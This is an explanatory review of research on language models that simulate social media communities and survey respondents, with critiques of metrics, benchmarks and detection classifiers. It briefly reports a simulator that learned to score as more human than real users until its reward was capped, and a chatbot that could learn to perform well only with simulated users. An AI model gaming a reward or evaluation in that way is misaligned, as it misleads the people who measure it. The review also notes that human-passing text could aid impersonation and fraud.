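|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad | good | good | good | good | good |
| Model | good | good | good | good | good | bad | bad | bad | bad | bad |

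Half the entries in each row are "bad", so the Jensen–Shannon distance between the two sets of shares is 0 and the match score is a perfect 1. But every prediction is wrong, and tossing a coin would get about five right.

Matching the mix can even lower accuracy. If a group reacts badly to a share p of events, and a model predicts a bad reaction to a share q of them without any idea which events provoke the group, then

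accuracy = pq + (1 − p)(1 − q).

If a group reacts badly to 70 percent of events, a model that always predicts a bad reaction is right 70 percent of the time. A model that predicts a bad reaction for a random 70 percent of events matches the group's overall mix of reactions but is right only 58 percent of the time. Cohen's kappa is 0 for both models, so neither predicts reactions better than chance.

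Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reliability in LLM-based Human Behavior Simulation*, found such conflicts in practice. They gave three models more and more information about the people to imitate. After each addition, they measured how many individuals' answers the model got right and how well its overall shares matched the group's. The two measures usually moved together, but in 26 percent of the steps one improved while the other got worse. One task used Chinese social media posts about the collapse of Luckin Coffee's share price. In one step of this task, the share of people whom Alibaba's Qwen3-235B classed as amused bystanders fell from 38.0 to 34.2 percent, closer to the real 25.3 percent, but its accuracy on individuals also fell, by about 5 percent.

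### How CARE compares reactions to the news

Researchers have tried for some years to predict reactions to specific news. *Measuring the Effect of Influential Messages on Varying Personas* (2023) introduced a test with 13,357 Twitter responses to 3,847 headlines. Wen, Lim and Ma (2026), in *Handle with CARE*, did this for whole communities.

They collected Reddit posts from 2020 that mentioned the coronavirus, linked to a news article and had at least ten comments. They chose 207 communities that discussed the pandemic for most of the year and shared many of the same articles, then drew at most one post per community per month. From each post they took up to five of the most upvoted direct replies. This gave them 9,947 comments on 2,166 articles.

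Two Google models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, each wrote one comment per post under three prompts:

- the headline and the first 500 characters of the article, with no community named;
- the same text with the name of the community;
- the name and the community's description of itself, with an instruction to reason step by step before writing.

OpenAI's GPT-5 then labelled the tone of every human and synthetic comment with one adjective, such as "sarcastic" or "hopeful". Wen and colleagues sorted the 362 adjectives into 141 groups of synonyms and assigned each a positive, negative, neutral or mixed attitude.

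Three people each checked GPT-5's labels on the same 207 comments, one per community, and accepted 95 to 96 percent of them. They saw each label before judging it, and agreeing that a word fits is easier than choosing the same word independently. They also checked only comments by real users, so GPT-5 could still make different mistakes on synthetic text. GPT-5 was also given each community's name, and associations with that name could have made its labels for real and synthetic comments more alike.

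### Better profiles, but no better aim

Wen and colleagues first compared each community's average attitude and how much it varied between posts. They checked whether the models' comments ranked the 207 communities in the same order as the human-written comments did. Naming the community greatly improved the ranking for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while Gemini 2.5 Pro's ranking improved with each addition to the prompt. The differences in tone between communities also became more realistic.

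A model that was far too negative about everything would still get a perfect score if it ranked the communities correctly. Across the whole dataset, the models' mix of tones was about equally far from the human mix under every prompt, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.39 to 0.42.

The table gives the results for individual posts. A tone counts as a match if GPT-5 gave the same adjective to at least one of the human comments on that post.

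| Model and prompt | Attitude matches | Tone matches | Sarcastic comments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, no community | 0.63 | 0.36 | 37.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, name | 0.62 | 0.35 | 30.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, description and reasoning | 0.60 | 0.31 | 22.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, no community | 0.59 | 0.31 | 35.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, name | 0.63 | 0.34 | 28.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, description and reasoning | 0.62 | 0.31 | 22.5% |
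| Human comments | – | – | 22.2% |

The share of sarcasm fell to almost exactly the human level, but the models didn't get better at matching the reaction to each article. Wen and colleagues suspect that the longest prompt helped the models produce the right amount of sarcasm overall without helping them identify which news would provoke it.

For Gemini 3.1 Pro, naming the community in the prompt raised the rank correlation between real and synthetic attitudes across all posts from 0.13 to 0.34. This seems to contradict the previous point, but a model can achieve that increase just by writing more cheerfully for communities that are usually more cheerful. Calculating the correlation within each community would show whether the model also distinguished between events.

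### Random tones and top comments as yardsticks

To put the scores in context, Wen and colleagues built reference sets that contain no model output. One assigns each post a random tone from the list of 362, another assigns it the tone of its most upvoted comment, and two more mix random tones with those of top comments.

| Reference | Attitude matches | Tone matches |
|---|---|---|
| All random | 0.40 | 0.01 |
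| Half random, half top comments | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| One quarter random, three quarters top comments | 0.62 | 0.76 |
| All top comments | 0.68 | 1.00 |

On attitude, the models did about as well as the mixture that was three-quarters top comments. Even a real comment matched the community's overall attitude only 68 percent of the time, because members disagree. The models' scores were 68 to 82 percent of the way from the floor of 0.40 to this ceiling of 0.68, so better prompts had little room to raise them.

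The models matched tone no better than a mixture in which about one third of the comments were top comments. The ceiling on this scale is artificial, because a top comment always matches a set that includes it. Comparing one human comment with the others on the same post would give a fairer ceiling.

The floor for tone is too low. About 22 percent of the human comments are sarcastic, and a post has 4.5 comments on average. If sarcasm were spread evenly, about 32 percent of posts (0.78^4.5) would have no sarcastic comment. A program that always answered "sarcastic" would then match the other 68 percent, nearly twice as many as either model. Sarcasm probably clusters on certain posts, which would lower that score, but the program would still beat both models unless posts with any sarcasm averaged nearly three sarcastic comments.

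The drop in tone matches from 0.36 to 0.31 therefore doesn't prove that Gemini 2.5 Pro got worse at predicting how a community would react to a particular article. Its share of sarcastic comments also fell from 37 to 22 percent, and sarcastic comments were likely to match the human tone. Wen and colleagues could separate the two effects by also comparing each synthetic comment with human comments on a different article from the same community. Only the improvement over that score would reflect the reaction to the event.

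### Too negative instead of too positive

The studies of emotion described earlier mostly found models too cheerful. But in Wen and colleagues' test, both models were too negative whenever the community's reaction wasn't negative. Naming the community reduced the error by 31 percent in one model and 43 percent in the other. The prompts asked for a "Reddit-style" comment, which may have encouraged sarcasm, and the list of tones counts all sarcasm as negative.

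Jain, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLMs to Mimic the Conversational Dynamics of Reddit Communities*, report that an older Gemini model also expressed too much anger and too little joy when imitating users of r/science, but their statistics show the opposite. They subtracted the model's score from the real comment's, and the average difference was negative for joy and positive for anger, which means the model's comments contained more joy and less anger than the real ones.

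### Which communities gained

Wen and colleagues also counted the communities whose tone matches became more or less frequent, this time treating synonyms as matches.

| Change of prompt | Gemini 2.5 Pro: better / worse | Gemini 3.1 Pro: better / worse |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the name | 79 / 85 | 95 / 75 |
| Adding the description and reasoning | 59 / 93 | 53 / 86 |
| Whole change | 71 / 103 | 88 / 88 |

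Wen and colleagues conclude that context helps some communities and harms others. But each community has only about 11 posts, so a single comment changes its score by about 9 percentage points. If they had run the same prompt twice, roughly 80 communities would have appeared to improve and 80 to get worse by chance. The even split for Gemini 3.1 Pro is therefore no evidence of unequal effects. Chance is less likely to explain the split of 71 and 103, but the drop in sarcasm could explain part of it.

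Generating several comments per post would reduce the noise. *Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* (2026) ran each model five times on every test case and reported how much the results varied.

### Top comments, single attempts and one year of news

Upvotes are an imperfect guide to a community's views, even apart from who votes. In an experiment in *Random Voting Effects in Social-Digital Spaces* (2015), a single random upvote or downvote changed the average final score of Reddit posts. *Content Quality vs. Attention Allocation* (2024) found that earlier comments in mental-health forums got more upvotes than their extra time on the page would explain. The five top comments may therefore partly represent the people who replied first. Selecting comments by votes can also change the tone. *Top Comment or Flop Comment?* (2020) found that the most and least upvoted comments on the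 *Guardian* newspaper's website differed in sentiment, even after it corrected for their position.

A single synthetic comment can't represent a divided community. If three top comments are angry and two are hopeful, either an angry or a hopeful synthetic comment counts as a match, but neither reproduces the split. *From Individuals to Crowds* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by predicting how 731 users of Weibo, a Chinese social network, reacted to three news topics, which allowed comparison of both each user's emotion and the overall mix of emotions for each topic.

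An ordinary Qwen model matched 8.0 percent of users' emotions about a ban on recruiting only from top universities. Zhang and colleagues' system, which they had fine-tuned on Weibo posts, matched 43.5 percent. Its overall mix of emotions was also closer to the real one, with a divergence of 0.26 compared with 0.68 for the ordinary model. Training may therefore improve both kinds of match where a longer prompt doesn't.

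All of Wen and colleagues' events come from 2020 and concern one subject, the pandemic. The Gemini models were trained on later text, so they may have had information about the pandemic's course that people commenting at the time lacked. Only the longest prompt stated that the news was from 2020. That prompt also added the description and the reasoning, so it's unclear which change reduced the sarcasm. The training data may also have included some of the original threads, which would make the task easier than predicting reactions to new events. In *Mind the Gaps* (2026), simulated copies of real people gave responses to new material that had a correlation of only about 0.20 with those people's own.

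### How CommunityBench turns votes into preferences

CommunityBench covers far more communities, 6,919 in all, but its questions are mostly about which comments a community prefers. Lin and Wei gave 17 models a profile of a community and four kinds of task:

- choose the comment the community likes best, usually from four;
- predict how the community's preferences divide among the comments;
- identify the community from its preferences;
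- write a reply in the community's style.

For the second task, Lin and Wei estimate how many upvotes each comment received, add a few imaginary ones to steady the result, and divide by the total:

share of comment i = (rk + Uᵢ) / Σ (rk + Uⱼ).

U is the estimated number of upvotes, r is the fraction of the post's votes that are upvotes, and k is the number of imaginary votes. Suppose r is 0.8, k is 10, and 80 percent of the votes on each comment are also upvotes.

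| Comment's score | Estimated upvotes and downvotes | Upvotes plus rk | Preference share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 80 and 20 | 88 | 55% |
| 30 | 40 and 10 | 48 | 30% |
| 6 | 8 and 2 | 16 | 10% |
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 8 | 5% |

Every comment that received votes has the same approval rate, but one gets 55 percent of the preference and another gets 10 percent. The difference comes entirely from how many people voted on each comment, which depends partly on how early it appeared.

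### A close distribution without the right favourite

The table shows results for five of the models, which date from 2024 and 2025. The divergence measures the gap between predicted and estimated preference shares. Rank agreement is 1 if the model puts the comments in the right order and about 0 if its order is random.

| Model | Picks the favourite | Divergence | Rank agreement | Identifies the community | Writing rating |
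|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 40% | 0.136 | 0.15 | 82% | 206 |
| GPT-4o | 39% | 0.131 | 0.14 | 84% | 256 |
| Grok-4 | 37% | 0.114 | 0.17 | 82% | 479 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 32% | 0.113 | 0.01 | 29% | 812 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30% | 0.246 | 0.04 | 47% | −166 |

Choosing among four comments at random would find the favourite 25 percent of the time, so the best model is only 15 points above chance. DeepSeek-R1 had the lowest divergence of all 17 models but barely predicted the order of the comments. A model that spreads its prediction evenly would produce this pattern. In the example above, giving each comment 25 percent results in a divergence of about 0.12, close to the best scores in the benchmark. Lin and Wei don't report what equal shares would score on their data.

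The models also earned their high scores for identifying communities mostly by recognising what each community talks about, rather than what it approves of. When Lin and Wei hid the preference shares and left only the text, GPT-4o kept 92 percent of its accuracy and DeepSeek-V3 kept 94 percent.

### Why small communities do worse

Accuracy was clearly lower for communities with few subscribers. Lin and Wei attribute this to the smaller amount of data available about them. Noise in the correct answers may contribute too. In a small community a few votes can decide which comment counts as the favourite, and even a perfect model would often miss a favourite chosen that way.

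The models did better when given actual conversations instead of a summary. Training is harder for a small group because it has less text to train on. *The Language of Approval* (2025) found that an upvote predictor works better for communities with distinctive language when trained on their own comments, and better for more typical communities when trained on comments from many communities. The shortage of training data is therefore most serious for small communities with distinctive language.

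### Models as judges of the writing

Lin and Wei had three models (GPT-4o, Grok-4-Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash) read pairs of model-written replies and vote on which better fitted the community's profile, rather than comparing the replies with the community's own comments. GPT-4o had also written the profiles and some of the replies being judged. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that models tend to favour their own output even after allowing for its quality, and *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites similar findings for models from the same family. This bias can't explain why DeepSeek-R1 came first, because no DeepSeek model was a judge.

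The majority vote matched human annotators on 97 percent of the wins and 90 percent of the ties. But the annotators used the same profiles and didn't have to belong to the communities, so their agreement shows that people and models apply a profile in similar ways. If the profile is a caricature, both will prefer the reply that exaggerates it.

Voting removes mistakes that judges make independently but not those they share. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five model judges had a preference for formatted text that human readers did not share. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026), models' ratings of wordiness had a correlation of 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings.

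A judge can also rank models correctly and still make a poor one look better than it is. In Zhang and colleagues' study, the model judge's scores correlated at 0.89 with human scores, but on the recruitment topic the judge scored the ordinary Qwen model 11 points below the best system, while people scored it 26 points below.

*VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gives direct evidence that models are poor at recognising what communities value. The study tested whether models could tell if Reddit comments were among the most upvoted in their community. GPT-4o scored at best 0.62 on a scale where guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. Much smaller classifiers, each trained on one community's comments, averaged 0.74. With simple prompts, the models rejected over 80 percent of the comments that communities valued, often because the comments were short, joking or profane. A judge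 with the same preferences would mark down a reply for sounding like a real member. Lin and Wei had real comments on every post, so they could also have measured how far each reply was from those comments.

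## Text that passes as human and text that sounds like the group

Researchers call a reply "authentic" in two senses. It may sound like something a person would write, or like something a member of a particular group would write. Chu and colleagues, who measure authenticity among other qualities, mean that a tweet fits its community. *Next Reply Prediction X Dataset* (Münker, Schwager and colleagues, 2026) uses "linguistic authenticity" to mean how closely machine-written posts resemble human ones in general.

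### Two posts and two classifiers

Suppose a researcher wants text that represents the keto community and receives two posts. A person recovering from an eating disorder wrote the first: "ate breakfast today. calling that a win". A model wrote the second: "As a proud member of the keto community, I'm thrilled to share how healthy fats have transformed my wellness journey!" The first post is human but comes from the wrong group. Readers could easily tell which group the second post is meant to represent, but most would guess that a machine wrote it.

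| Post offered as keto text | Origin classifier | Detection classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Human post about recovery | Wrong group | Human |
| Machine-written post about keto | Right group | Machine |

An origin classifier is trained only on human text and assigns every post to one of its groups, so it can't label a post as machine-written. Chu and colleagues' fine-tuned models matched the score for human tweets on this test, but that doesn't show that their tweets pass as human. A *detection classifier* is trained on examples labelled as human-written or machine-written. It should label the recovery post as human-written, because a person wrote it.

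A detection classifier can still learn something about how a group writes if all its human examples come from that group. It may then label a model's text as machine-written because the jargon is wrong rather than because of general signs of machine writing. A researcher can check this by giving the classifier human posts from a different group. If it labels many of them as machine-written, its accuracy depends partly on recognizing how the first group writes.

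### Nine models replying on social media

In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language* (2025), Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues had nine open models imitate users of X, the similar network Bluesky, and Reddit's r/politics forum. Each model received a message and a description of the user who had replied to it, and wrote a one-sentence reply in that user's place. They then trained a classifier to distinguish human from synthetic replies, using equal numbers of each, and tested it on replies it hadn't seen.

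The classifier was right at least 85 percent of the time for every model on every platform, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Pagan and colleagues then tuned the prompts and the models, and had each model write 20 candidate replies and a program choose the most human-looking one. This lowered its accuracy to between 70 and 80 percent. Examples of a user's own writing consistently helped, but a description of the user made little difference.

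*Base models*, which are trained only to continue text, were harder to detect than models trained further as assistants. Larger size didn't make models harder to detect. A version of Llama with 70 billion parameters did no better than one with 8 billion.

*Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation* (Kang, Wright and colleagues, 2026) confirms the advantage of base models with seven pairs of models, each made up of a base model and its assistant-trained version. In one task, the model plays a traveller with a private list of preferences. When the other speaker opened by asking how the traveller was, the real person and the base model just said they were fine, but the assistant model immediately asked for outdoor seating and somewhere careful about COVID. Assistant models averaged 2.8 to 6.6 preferences per message, compared with 0.9 for people and 0.9 to 1.2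 for base models.

Kang and colleagues' base models scored 0.95 to 0.97 out of 1 on MAUVE, which measures the similarity between two collections of embeddings, yet Pagan and colleagues' classifier could identify base models' replies. The two studies used different models and prompts, and their measures also detect different things. MAUVE groups texts with similar embeddings and compares how many human and synthetic texts fall into each group. A classifier can use any difference that helps separate the texts, including small habits of style. Kang and colleagues warn against using embeddings of meaning to distinguish people from simulations, because such embeddings tend to leave out how a person says something.

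### Whether sounding human costs meaning

Pagan and colleagues also measured how close in meaning each synthetic reply was to the user's actual reply. With the standard prompt, the typical cosine similarity was about 0.2 on X and 0.3 on Bluesky.

They report no ceiling for these scores, but *ThreadBench* (Yu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) provides a rough one. It found an average similarity of 0.18 to 0.30 between two human comments in the same Reddit discussion, depending on the subject area. *ThreadBench* used a different embedding model, so the comparison is loose, but it suggests that the models' replies were about as close to the user's real reply as a stranger's would have been.

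Tuning the prompts made the replies harder to detect but slightly less similar in meaning to the real ones. Pagan and colleagues conclude that sounding human and matching meaning are competing goals. For their main evidence, they chose from the 20 candidate replies either the one closest in meaning to the real reply or the one that looked most human.

| Typical similarity to the real reply | Standard prompt | Closest in meaning of 20 | Most human-looking of 20 |
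|---|---|---|---|
| Bluesky | 0.36 | 0.51 | 0.32 |
| X | 0.19 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| Reddit | 0.25 | 0.36 | 0.19 |

A real forecast couldn't achieve the results in the middle column, because choosing the closest reply requires knowing the real one. The evidence also doesn't fully support the conclusion that looking human conflicts with matching the real reply's meaning. The two methods chose the same reply in 5 to 10 percent of cases, and chance would give 5 percent. If human-looking replies usually had the wrong meaning, the overlap should be below 5 percent. Choosing the reply closest in meaning also didn't generally make the text easier to detect. The two qualities look nearly unrelated among these candidates, and a selection rule that rewarded both could probably have improved both.

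Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test in *Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards*. They trained copies of a small Qwen model to imitate individual chatbot and Reddit users. One copy earned rewards for matching the content of the user's real reply. Another earned rewards when a judge model that had read the user's earlier messages couldn't tell the copy's reply from the real one.

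Both copies improved about equally in content, so learning to pass as the user didn't come at the expense of meaning. Rewards for content, however, didn't significantly improve how well the model passed as the user, according to a judge model. The first result calls for caution because one version of the model trained to pass as the user scored only 4.7 out of 100 for content on chat and 3.3 on Reddit, which left little room for a decline.

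Length may explain part of the apparent conflict. GPT-5 scored well for content on Reddit, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues think this is because its long replies covered more of the points the user had made. Its wordiness also made it sound like an assistant. If tuning shortens a model's replies to human length, content similarity could fall because a short reply has fewer chances to mention those points.

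### Copying the form of a comment

*Towards Simulating Social Media Users with LLMs* measures form and content separately in three languages. Three models predicted how users would reply to posts on X in English and German, and to articles on a Luxembourgish news site. The study then fine-tuned each model on 3,800 users' replies per language and tested it on 650 others. The table shows the results for Qwen3, before and after fine-tuning.

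| | Length compared with real replies | Word overlap (higher is better) | Distance in meaning (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.62 → 0.93 | 0.180 → 0.220 | 0.418 → 0.408 |
| German | 1.63 → 0.93 | 0.171 → 0.188 | 0.509 → 0.512 |
| Luxembourgish | 2.43 → 0.89 | 0.079 → 0.107 | 0.578 → 0.610 |

Fine-tuning taught the models what a comment on the site looks like but did little to help them predict what its author would say. It brought the length of the generated comments close to the human level in every language. Their meaning got slightly closer to that of the real comments in English, hardly changed in German and got further away in Luxembourgish, which the models had presumably seen much less of in their original training. The other two models followed the same pattern.

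The English results include individual failures of the same kind. Someone complained about a meeting that could have been an email, and the real user replied that this was the story of their life. Llama 3.1 answered "That is annoying" before fine-tuning and "You should be grateful you have a job" afterwards. A person could easily have written the second reply, but its attitude is the opposite of the real user's.

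Fine-tuning also makes text harder to detect, according to Münker and colleagues. Their dataset contains 1,000 real replies in English and 1,000 in German, each with the user's three previous exchanges and two synthetic replies. Qwen3 wrote one synthetic reply when prompted with those exchanges and the other after fine-tuning. A classifier sorted the replies into human, prompted and fine-tuned. The scores below are F1 scores, which fall when the classifier misses replies of a given kind or mislabels other replies as that kind.

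| Classifier and language | Human | Fine-tuned | Prompted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best combination of features, German | 0.67 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
| Best combination of features, English | 0.65 | 0.64 | 0.80 |
| Word counts only, English | 0.52 | 0.50 | 0.78 |

A classifier that identified every prompted reply but guessed between the other two kinds would score about 0.5 on each of those two. Using word counts alone, a program could therefore identify the prompted replies but could hardly tell the fine-tuned English replies from human ones. The fuller set of features, including grammar and emotion, still separated the fine-tuned replies from the human ones to some extent.

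### Discussions that agree too much

Some signs of machine writing appear only across a whole discussion. Yu and colleagues collected 9,817 Reddit discussions in eight subject areas and compared them with synthetic ones that started from real posts. OASIS simulates a social network of many model-driven users. SynthPAI gives models invented profiles, and its creators built it for research on inferring personal details, not for realistic debate. Yu and colleagues developed ThreadPDG themselves. The table shows results for all three methods with GPT-5.4 mini.

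| | Real | ThreadPDG | OASIS | SynthPAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments that open with agreement, by subject area | 6–9% | 5–8% | 23–44% | 20–34% |
| Comments that answer another comment | 46% | 47% | 0% | 85% |
| Typical length in words | 19 | 19 | 56 | 7 |

In one example, a user asked whether a monitor is better than a television for gaming. In SynthPAI's version, 31 of 80 comments began with "yep" or "yeah", and in OASIS's version, all 14 comments mentioned a desk.

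ThreadPDG comes close to the human rates partly because it works from the real discussion it is trying to reproduce. A planning model reads the entire discussion, including who replied to whom, and writes a plan for each comment that sets a target length and an opening style. A second model then writes the comments from these plans without seeing the originals. Because the method needs a real discussion to plan from, it can't forecast one that hasn't happened yet.

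Yu and colleagues also compared 150 synthetic discussions with 150 real ones on twelve measures, including repetition, politeness and disagreement. A method passes a measure if two statistical tests find no significant difference between its discussions and the real ones. Two samples of real discussions, compared with each other, passed 94 percent of the time, which is the ceiling. OASIS and SynthPAI passed 0 to 17 percent of the measures. ThreadPDG passed 58 to 100 percent with two newer models, but only 17 to 42 percent with GPT-4o mini. ThreadPDG uses measures of this kind to choose and combine the best parts of up to three drafts. With only one draft, it passed 25 to 67 percent with the newer models.

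### Why people are easier to fool

Yu and colleagues showed 436 people pairs of discussions, one real and one synthetic, and asked them to pick the real one or say they couldn't tell. By the researchers' count, people failed to distinguish 61.1 percent of the OASIS discussions from real ones, although OASIS failed nearly all the statistical tests and never had one user reply to another.

The counting rule makes the judges look worse than they were. A pair counted as "not distinguished" if the judges who were wrong or undecided outnumbered those who were right. If 7 of 15 judges chose correctly, 4 chose wrongly and 4 couldn't tell, the pair would count as a success for the simulator, even though more judges were right than wrong.

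Even so, people are poor at judging whether a single text was written by a human or a machine. In *Interrupting the Chain* (2026), people rated texts on a scale from human to machine, and the average ratings for GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o texts were close to the midpoint. They correctly identified the origin of truthful machine-written texts only 44.6 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing.

One reason is that a classifier learns from thousands of labelled examples, whereas a person usually has only a general idea of how machines write. Another is that many signs are weak in any one text. Across all subject areas, 35 percent of OASIS's comments opened with agreement, compared with 6 percent of real ones. Someone who knew this and judged single comments by their openings would be right

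½ × (0.35 + 0.94) = 65 percent

of the time. Given 20 comments from the same source, the person could call the source a machine if at least four opened with agreement. If the comments were independent, this rule would be right about 96 percent of the time.

Judging texts one at a time also rewards a model for lacking variety, the flattening described earlier. Kang and colleagues point out that a model could fool a judge every time by writing only the reply that seems most human. Real people write some odd replies, so they would score lower than the model. Kang and colleagues also discuss an earlier experiment in which judges took a GPT model for the human 70 percent of the time. They don't consider this a success, because judges who couldn't tell the difference would choose the model 50 percent of the time. They propose comparing whole collections of texts with a classifier that is retrained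 each time the model changes.

During training, Wang, Zhang and colleagues' model learned to produce replies that the judge scored as more human than the real ones, so they capped the reward at a certain score. When people later compared the model's chat replies with users' real ones, they still chose the model's 57 percent of the time.

### Cues that don't matter

A detection classifier uses whatever separates its two sets of examples, whether or not the difference matters. Suppose 70 percent of a model's replies but only 20 percent of people's are longer than 20 words. On an equal mix of the two, a classifier that uses only length will be right ½ × (0.70 + 0.80), or 75 percent of the time. That is as accurate as the classifier in Pagan and colleagues' study after tuning. Their prompt may have created such a cue, because it included an instruction to write one sentence, which real users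 were not given.

Pagan and colleagues trained a second classifier on features that people can interpret. On X, the numbers of hashtags and emojis were among the best cues. After tuning, these mattered less, and average word length became the best cue on all three platforms. The toxicity score remained useful throughout. A difference in emoji counts doesn't matter to a researcher who wants to know which side a group takes, but a difference in toxicity would be a serious problem for someone studying online hostility.

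Preparing the data can also create a cue. Chu and colleagues had stripped out hashtags and emojis, so a classifier that compared their models' output with the original tweets could probably identify much of the output from the missing symbols alone.

Researchers can test how much a classifier relies on cues such as length and emojis by cutting all the texts to the same length, deleting the emojis, and retraining the classifier to see how much accuracy remains. Yu and colleagues ran a similar check after finding that OASIS's comments were too alike. They repeated the comparison using only comments of at least 15 words and still found average similarities of 0.57 to 0.73, compared with 0.23 to 0.36 for real comments, so length wasn't the cause.

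Text without the cues that identify it as machine-written can still differ from human text in content. Before tuning, Llama 3.1 8B and Apertus were among the hardest to detect of the models Pagan and colleagues tested, but also among those that differed from people on the most topics and emotions.

### Whether detectable text disqualifies a model

Münker and colleagues argue that detectable differences threaten the validity of research that uses models in place of people. The argument is strongest when the text itself is the evidence. Their prompted model joined clauses and expressed positive emotion more often than people do, and a study of how a group argues can't rely on a model like that.

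Detectability matters most when another model learns from the simulated users, as when developers train a chatbot by having it talk to them. Kang and colleagues warn that if the chatbot can tell simulated users from real ones, it may learn to perform better only with the simulated ones. Even a trivial cue such as punctuation could cause this problem.

But many uses don't require text that passes as human. A researcher who wants to know what share of a group opposes a policy can use clumsy prose if the positions are right. In an experiment where people talk to simulated group members, the text does need to pass as human to the participants, so human judges are a suitable test despite their weaknesses.

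A mathematical limit explains why success and failure at detection are not equally informative. Suppose a classifier compares equal numbers of synthetic posts and posts by the group, and no classifier could do better than its accuracy a. The share of posts with any given property, such as anger or opposition to a policy, can then differ between the two collections by at most

2a − 1.

If a is 55 percent, no such share can be off by more than 10 percentage points. If a is 80 percent, the share of angry posts could be off by 60 points or not at all. A model has therefore passed a very broad test if nobody can tell its text from the group's, but a model whose text is detectable may still be accurate on the property that matters. Researchers never know that their classifier is the best possible, so failing to detect the model's text is weaker evidence than the formula implies. The limit also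 applies only to the collection as a whole, not to the group's reaction to a particular event.

Text that passes as a particular person or group can also be misused. Wang, Zhang and colleagues note that their method is well suited to impersonation and fraud, and they recommend marking synthetic text so that others can identify it. A hidden mark would make the text detectable without changing the opinions or emotions it expresses, and would help later researchers keep synthetic posts out of their reference text.

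## Whether written text and questionnaire answers agree

Posts can replace a survey as the standard for judging a model only if people express the same views in both. Researchers can test this by comparing people's posts with their survey answers.

### The same people's tweets and survey answers

Joseph, Shugars and colleagues (2021), in *(Mis)alignment Between Stance Expressed in Social Media Data and Public Opinion Surveys*, studied 1,129 Americans who had answered an online survey and volunteered their Twitter names. The surveys ran from April 2020 to February 2021. The study covered Donald Trump, lockdowns, face masks and COVID-19 vaccines.

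For each topic, the researchers classed people as for, against or neutral by their survey answers. They drew similar numbers from each class, and from light, moderate and heavy tweeters, and took one tweet per person. Two researchers read each tweet and judged which side its author was on. The table shows how often that judgement matched the author's survey answer, leaving out people who were neutral in the survey.

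| Position readers saw in the tweet | Author took the same side in the survey |
|---|---|
| For Trump, or against masks, vaccines or lockdowns | Over 90% |
| Against Trump | About 75% |
| For masks or for vaccines | About 70% |

The mismatches mostly ran in one direction, with people appearing more liberal on Twitter than in the survey.

The 30 percent error for masks would be much smaller in an ordinary sample, because the study deliberately included about as many opponents as supporters. If readers recognised nearly every supporter, a 30 percent error implies that about 43 percent of opponents had posted a tweet that looked supportive (0.43/1.43 = 0.30). Among the people who gave Twitter names, 66 percent supported masks in the survey and 15 percent opposed them. At those shares, opponents would make up only about 9 percent of apparent supporters.

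Neutral people were a bigger problem. In the survey, 44 percent were neutral on vaccines and 37 percent on lockdowns, but readers almost never confidently judged a tweet to be neutral. Joseph and colleagues suspect that people tweet about a subject once they have made up their minds. A model that reproduced the tweets perfectly would therefore leave out undecided people.

Timing explains part of the disagreement. Most of the mask surveys took place in May and June 2020, but most tweets about masks came later, and many vaccine tweets were from people who had just been vaccinated. To find out how much opinions had changed, the researchers compared the same person's answers in different surveys. Those answers agreed with each other substantially more often than tweets agreed with survey answers, even over similar gaps in time, so changes of opinion can't explain all of the disagreement.

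A single tweet is weak evidence of anyone's opinion, and some tweets were hard to interpret. For example, parents complained that home-schooling exhausted them, although many of them supported lockdowns. For 61 percent of the lockdown tweets, neither reader was very confident, and agreement between readers was only 0.40 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance.

Averaging over many tweets gives a better match. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) collected 4.76 million tweets from users who followed only Democratic politicians and another 4.76 million from users who followed only Republican ones. They compared these with a national election survey in which 3,080 adults rated 30 public figures and social groups from 0 to 100. A simple program measured how positive the tweets mentioning each name were. It correctly identified which party's supporters gave the higher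 rating for 28 of the 30 names, whereas always answering "Democrats" would have been right for 21.

This test is easier than matching survey percentages because only the direction of the difference has to be right. The tweets were a less reliable measure of how popular someone was. The researchers used them to rank 16 public figures, and Andrew Yang, a candidate for the 2020 Democratic nomination, came first among Democrats and third among Republicans. They suspect that Twitter users are not typical of either party's voters.

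### Asking one model in several ways

A language model's answers also depend on how a researcher asks. In *Break the Checkbox*, Kabir, Abrar and Ananiadou (2025) compared models with two sources of data on national cultures, the World Values Survey and Hofstede's cultural dimensions. The models matched the human data better when they didn't have to pick one of the listed options. Minor changes, such as reordering the options, also affected their answers. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan and Casper (2025) likewise found that small changes in method can alter the results of cultural alignment tests. They question whether a match on a few issues predicts a match on others.

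Shen, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies*, put 206 World Values Survey questions to models from 2024 and earlier, and obtained the answers in three ways:

- from the probability of the next letter, such as "A";
- from the probability of the whole answer, such as "A. Strongly agree";
- by letting the model write ten replies and counting the letters it chose.

With all three methods, the models' answers changed when the researchers reworded the instructions or changed the order or labels of the options. Larger models' answers changed less. With some models, a space before the letter "A" changed more than half of the answers. The third method is called "text generation", but the prompt still lists the options and asks for a letter, so its results don't show what a model would write without the options.

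Shen and colleagues then tested whether a model's stated values predict which actions it approves of. In one scenario, a person's spouse suggests that their elderly parents move in. The model rated two responses, preparing a room and finding a care home nearby, and the researchers compared these ratings with its answer about how important family is. In most cases the correlation was between 0.1 and 0.3, and even at 0.3 the stated values account for only 9 percent of the variation in the ratings.

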